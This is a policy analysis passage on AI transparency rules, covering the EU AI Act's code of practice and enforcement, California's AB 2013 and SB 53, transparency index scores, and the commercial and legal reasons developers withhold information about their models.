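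Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. In its Model Documentation Form, they record the required information in one place and explain how and why they made their key training choices. The form marks which items are for regulators and which are for companies that build on the model. Seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed the whole code by the end of 2025, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed.

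Companies that signed at least part of the code scored 11.2 points higher in the Index than the others. The code appeared midway through the scoring, and open companies may be more willing to sign, so the gap isn't evidence that the code works. One of the Index's leaders helped write the code, but he and his colleagues say they don't think his role affected the scores.

### What the EU makes public

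Developers of general-purpose models also have to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's template for this summary covers, among other things, the kinds of data and the main websites the developer copied from. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

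A writer could use such a summary to find out whether a developer copied text from a particular website, but it is much less useful for learning why the developer thought the text was suitable. In effect, the EU lets regulators ask for these reasons, while the public gets mostly facts.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many companies had published only a thin summary or none. The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including those that had not published the form, how they complied with copyright rules.

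The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require changes, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in their dealings with regulators, says that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office asked leading developers about the security of their models and how much access they gave to outside evaluators. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then be fined.

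In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The questions are useful because an incident is often the first sign that an assumption in a risk assessment was false, and the companies have to say what they now believe instead.

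### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 and SB 53 both took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Most of the 12 items the summary must cover are factual, such as whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information. But developers must also describe how the data serve the system's intended purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. A sentence or two on each of these would probably be enough, since the law requires only a high-level summary.

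xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, force it to speak against its will, and leave it unsure what to disclose. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. If a developer can comply with a general summary, the threat to its secrets is smaller than xAI suggests, but so is the benefit to critics.

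California's SB 53 covers frontier models and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds and decide whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services unpublished summaries of the risks from using models inside the company.

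The law requires developers to give reasons in two situations. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years.

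Both rules are useful. If a company raised the level of danger it was willing to accept, readers could examine its reason for the change as well as the new threshold. But the company doesn't have to defend its original threshold in the same way. A company that starts with a lax framework and never changes it may therefore have less to explain than one that starts with a strict framework and relaxes it slightly.

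California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3 per cent, or $300 million. The California law therefore depends more on embarrassment and on protections for employees who report problems than on fines.

### Why companies hold back

Companies mostly cite competition as their reason for withholding information. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry says the company withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google says that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might help attackers learn more about its models. It also says that details of its training data could help people poison the data, which means planting text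 to corrupt a model.

These concerns are reasonable for some information. IBM disclosed its computing power and the cost of its model, but it put that cost at only an estimated $10 million, so its methods may be worth less to rivals than Google's. The argument is much weaker for information such as the overlap between training data and a public benchmark. Disclosing that a model had already seen 5 per cent of the questions would help customers judge how far to trust its score while revealing little to rivals.

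Developers could also disclose many assumptions without revealing how they train their models. For example, the company that hires all its raters in one country could say it assumes they resemble its users elsewhere. This would expose a possible weakness, which gives the company a different reason not to disclose it.

Lawsuits give companies a strong reason not to reveal weaknesses. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and other developers are still in court. If naming a data source raised a company's chance of losing a similarly large case by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $75 million. The maximum EU fine for a company with an annual turnover of $2 billion is $60 million, so the company might rationally accept the fine rather than name the source. The AI Office's power to take a model off the market may therefore matter more than its power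 to fine.

Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid very low scores but "lack incentives to be highly transparent". Their results fit this. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five got between 31 and 46. Four companies that mainly sell to businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions and may go elsewhere if it gets no answers. Four companies are too few to prove that business customers make developers more transparent, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

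Ten other companies did not take part in the Index. One said its team was too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

Requiring companies to answer doesn't ensure that they think about the answers. For the 2025 edition, the researchers sent companies an example of a good disclosure for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the example's format. A shared format makes answers easier to compare, and IBM's contained real information. But copying can spread mistakes, as it did with Google's data cards. If regulators publish a model answer to the question about "rationale and assumptions", many companies will probably copy it.

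### Regulators and other readers

A company can explain its reasons to a regulator in confidence, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets. This also fits Nguyen's preference for having experts answer to other experts. The code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing some of the same information, but doesn't require it.

The weakness is that the regulator may be the only critic. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' "self-declarations". They want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that one of the three, Pour Demain, had already found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and had recommended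 at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so it isn't neutral about how many staff are needed. But checking whether an assumption is justified does take much more work than checking that a form is complete.

Employees can help check the file because they know whether the reasons in it are the ones the company acted on. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them and another for companies that build on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, 2026). Employees are less likely to report an assumption that everyone at the company shares, so outside evaluators need to see the reasons as well as the results.

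Another approach is to write each document for a particular reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first ask who will read a report and what decision it will inform. They borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the reader's decision. This is close to the definition of a load-bearing assumption, except that the decision is the reader's, not the developer's. Both have an interest in this approach, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

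A company whose raters were all in one country would write a separate document for each kind of reader. A business thinking of using the company's chatbot in Brazil needs to know that none of the raters were Brazilian. An investor needs to know whether complaints from abroad could hurt sales. A regulator needs to know why the company thought one country was enough. Three documents take more work to write than one, but each could be short, and no reader would have to search through a 30,000-word system card.

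The EU's rules require developers to disclose different information to different readers. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what they must tell companies that build on their models. The list covers how to integrate the model and where its training data came from, but not the rationale and assumptions behind the developer's design choices. A company that adapts a model for hospitals therefore has no right under these rules to learn what the developer assumed about patients, even though it must decide whether those assumptions hold in hospitals.
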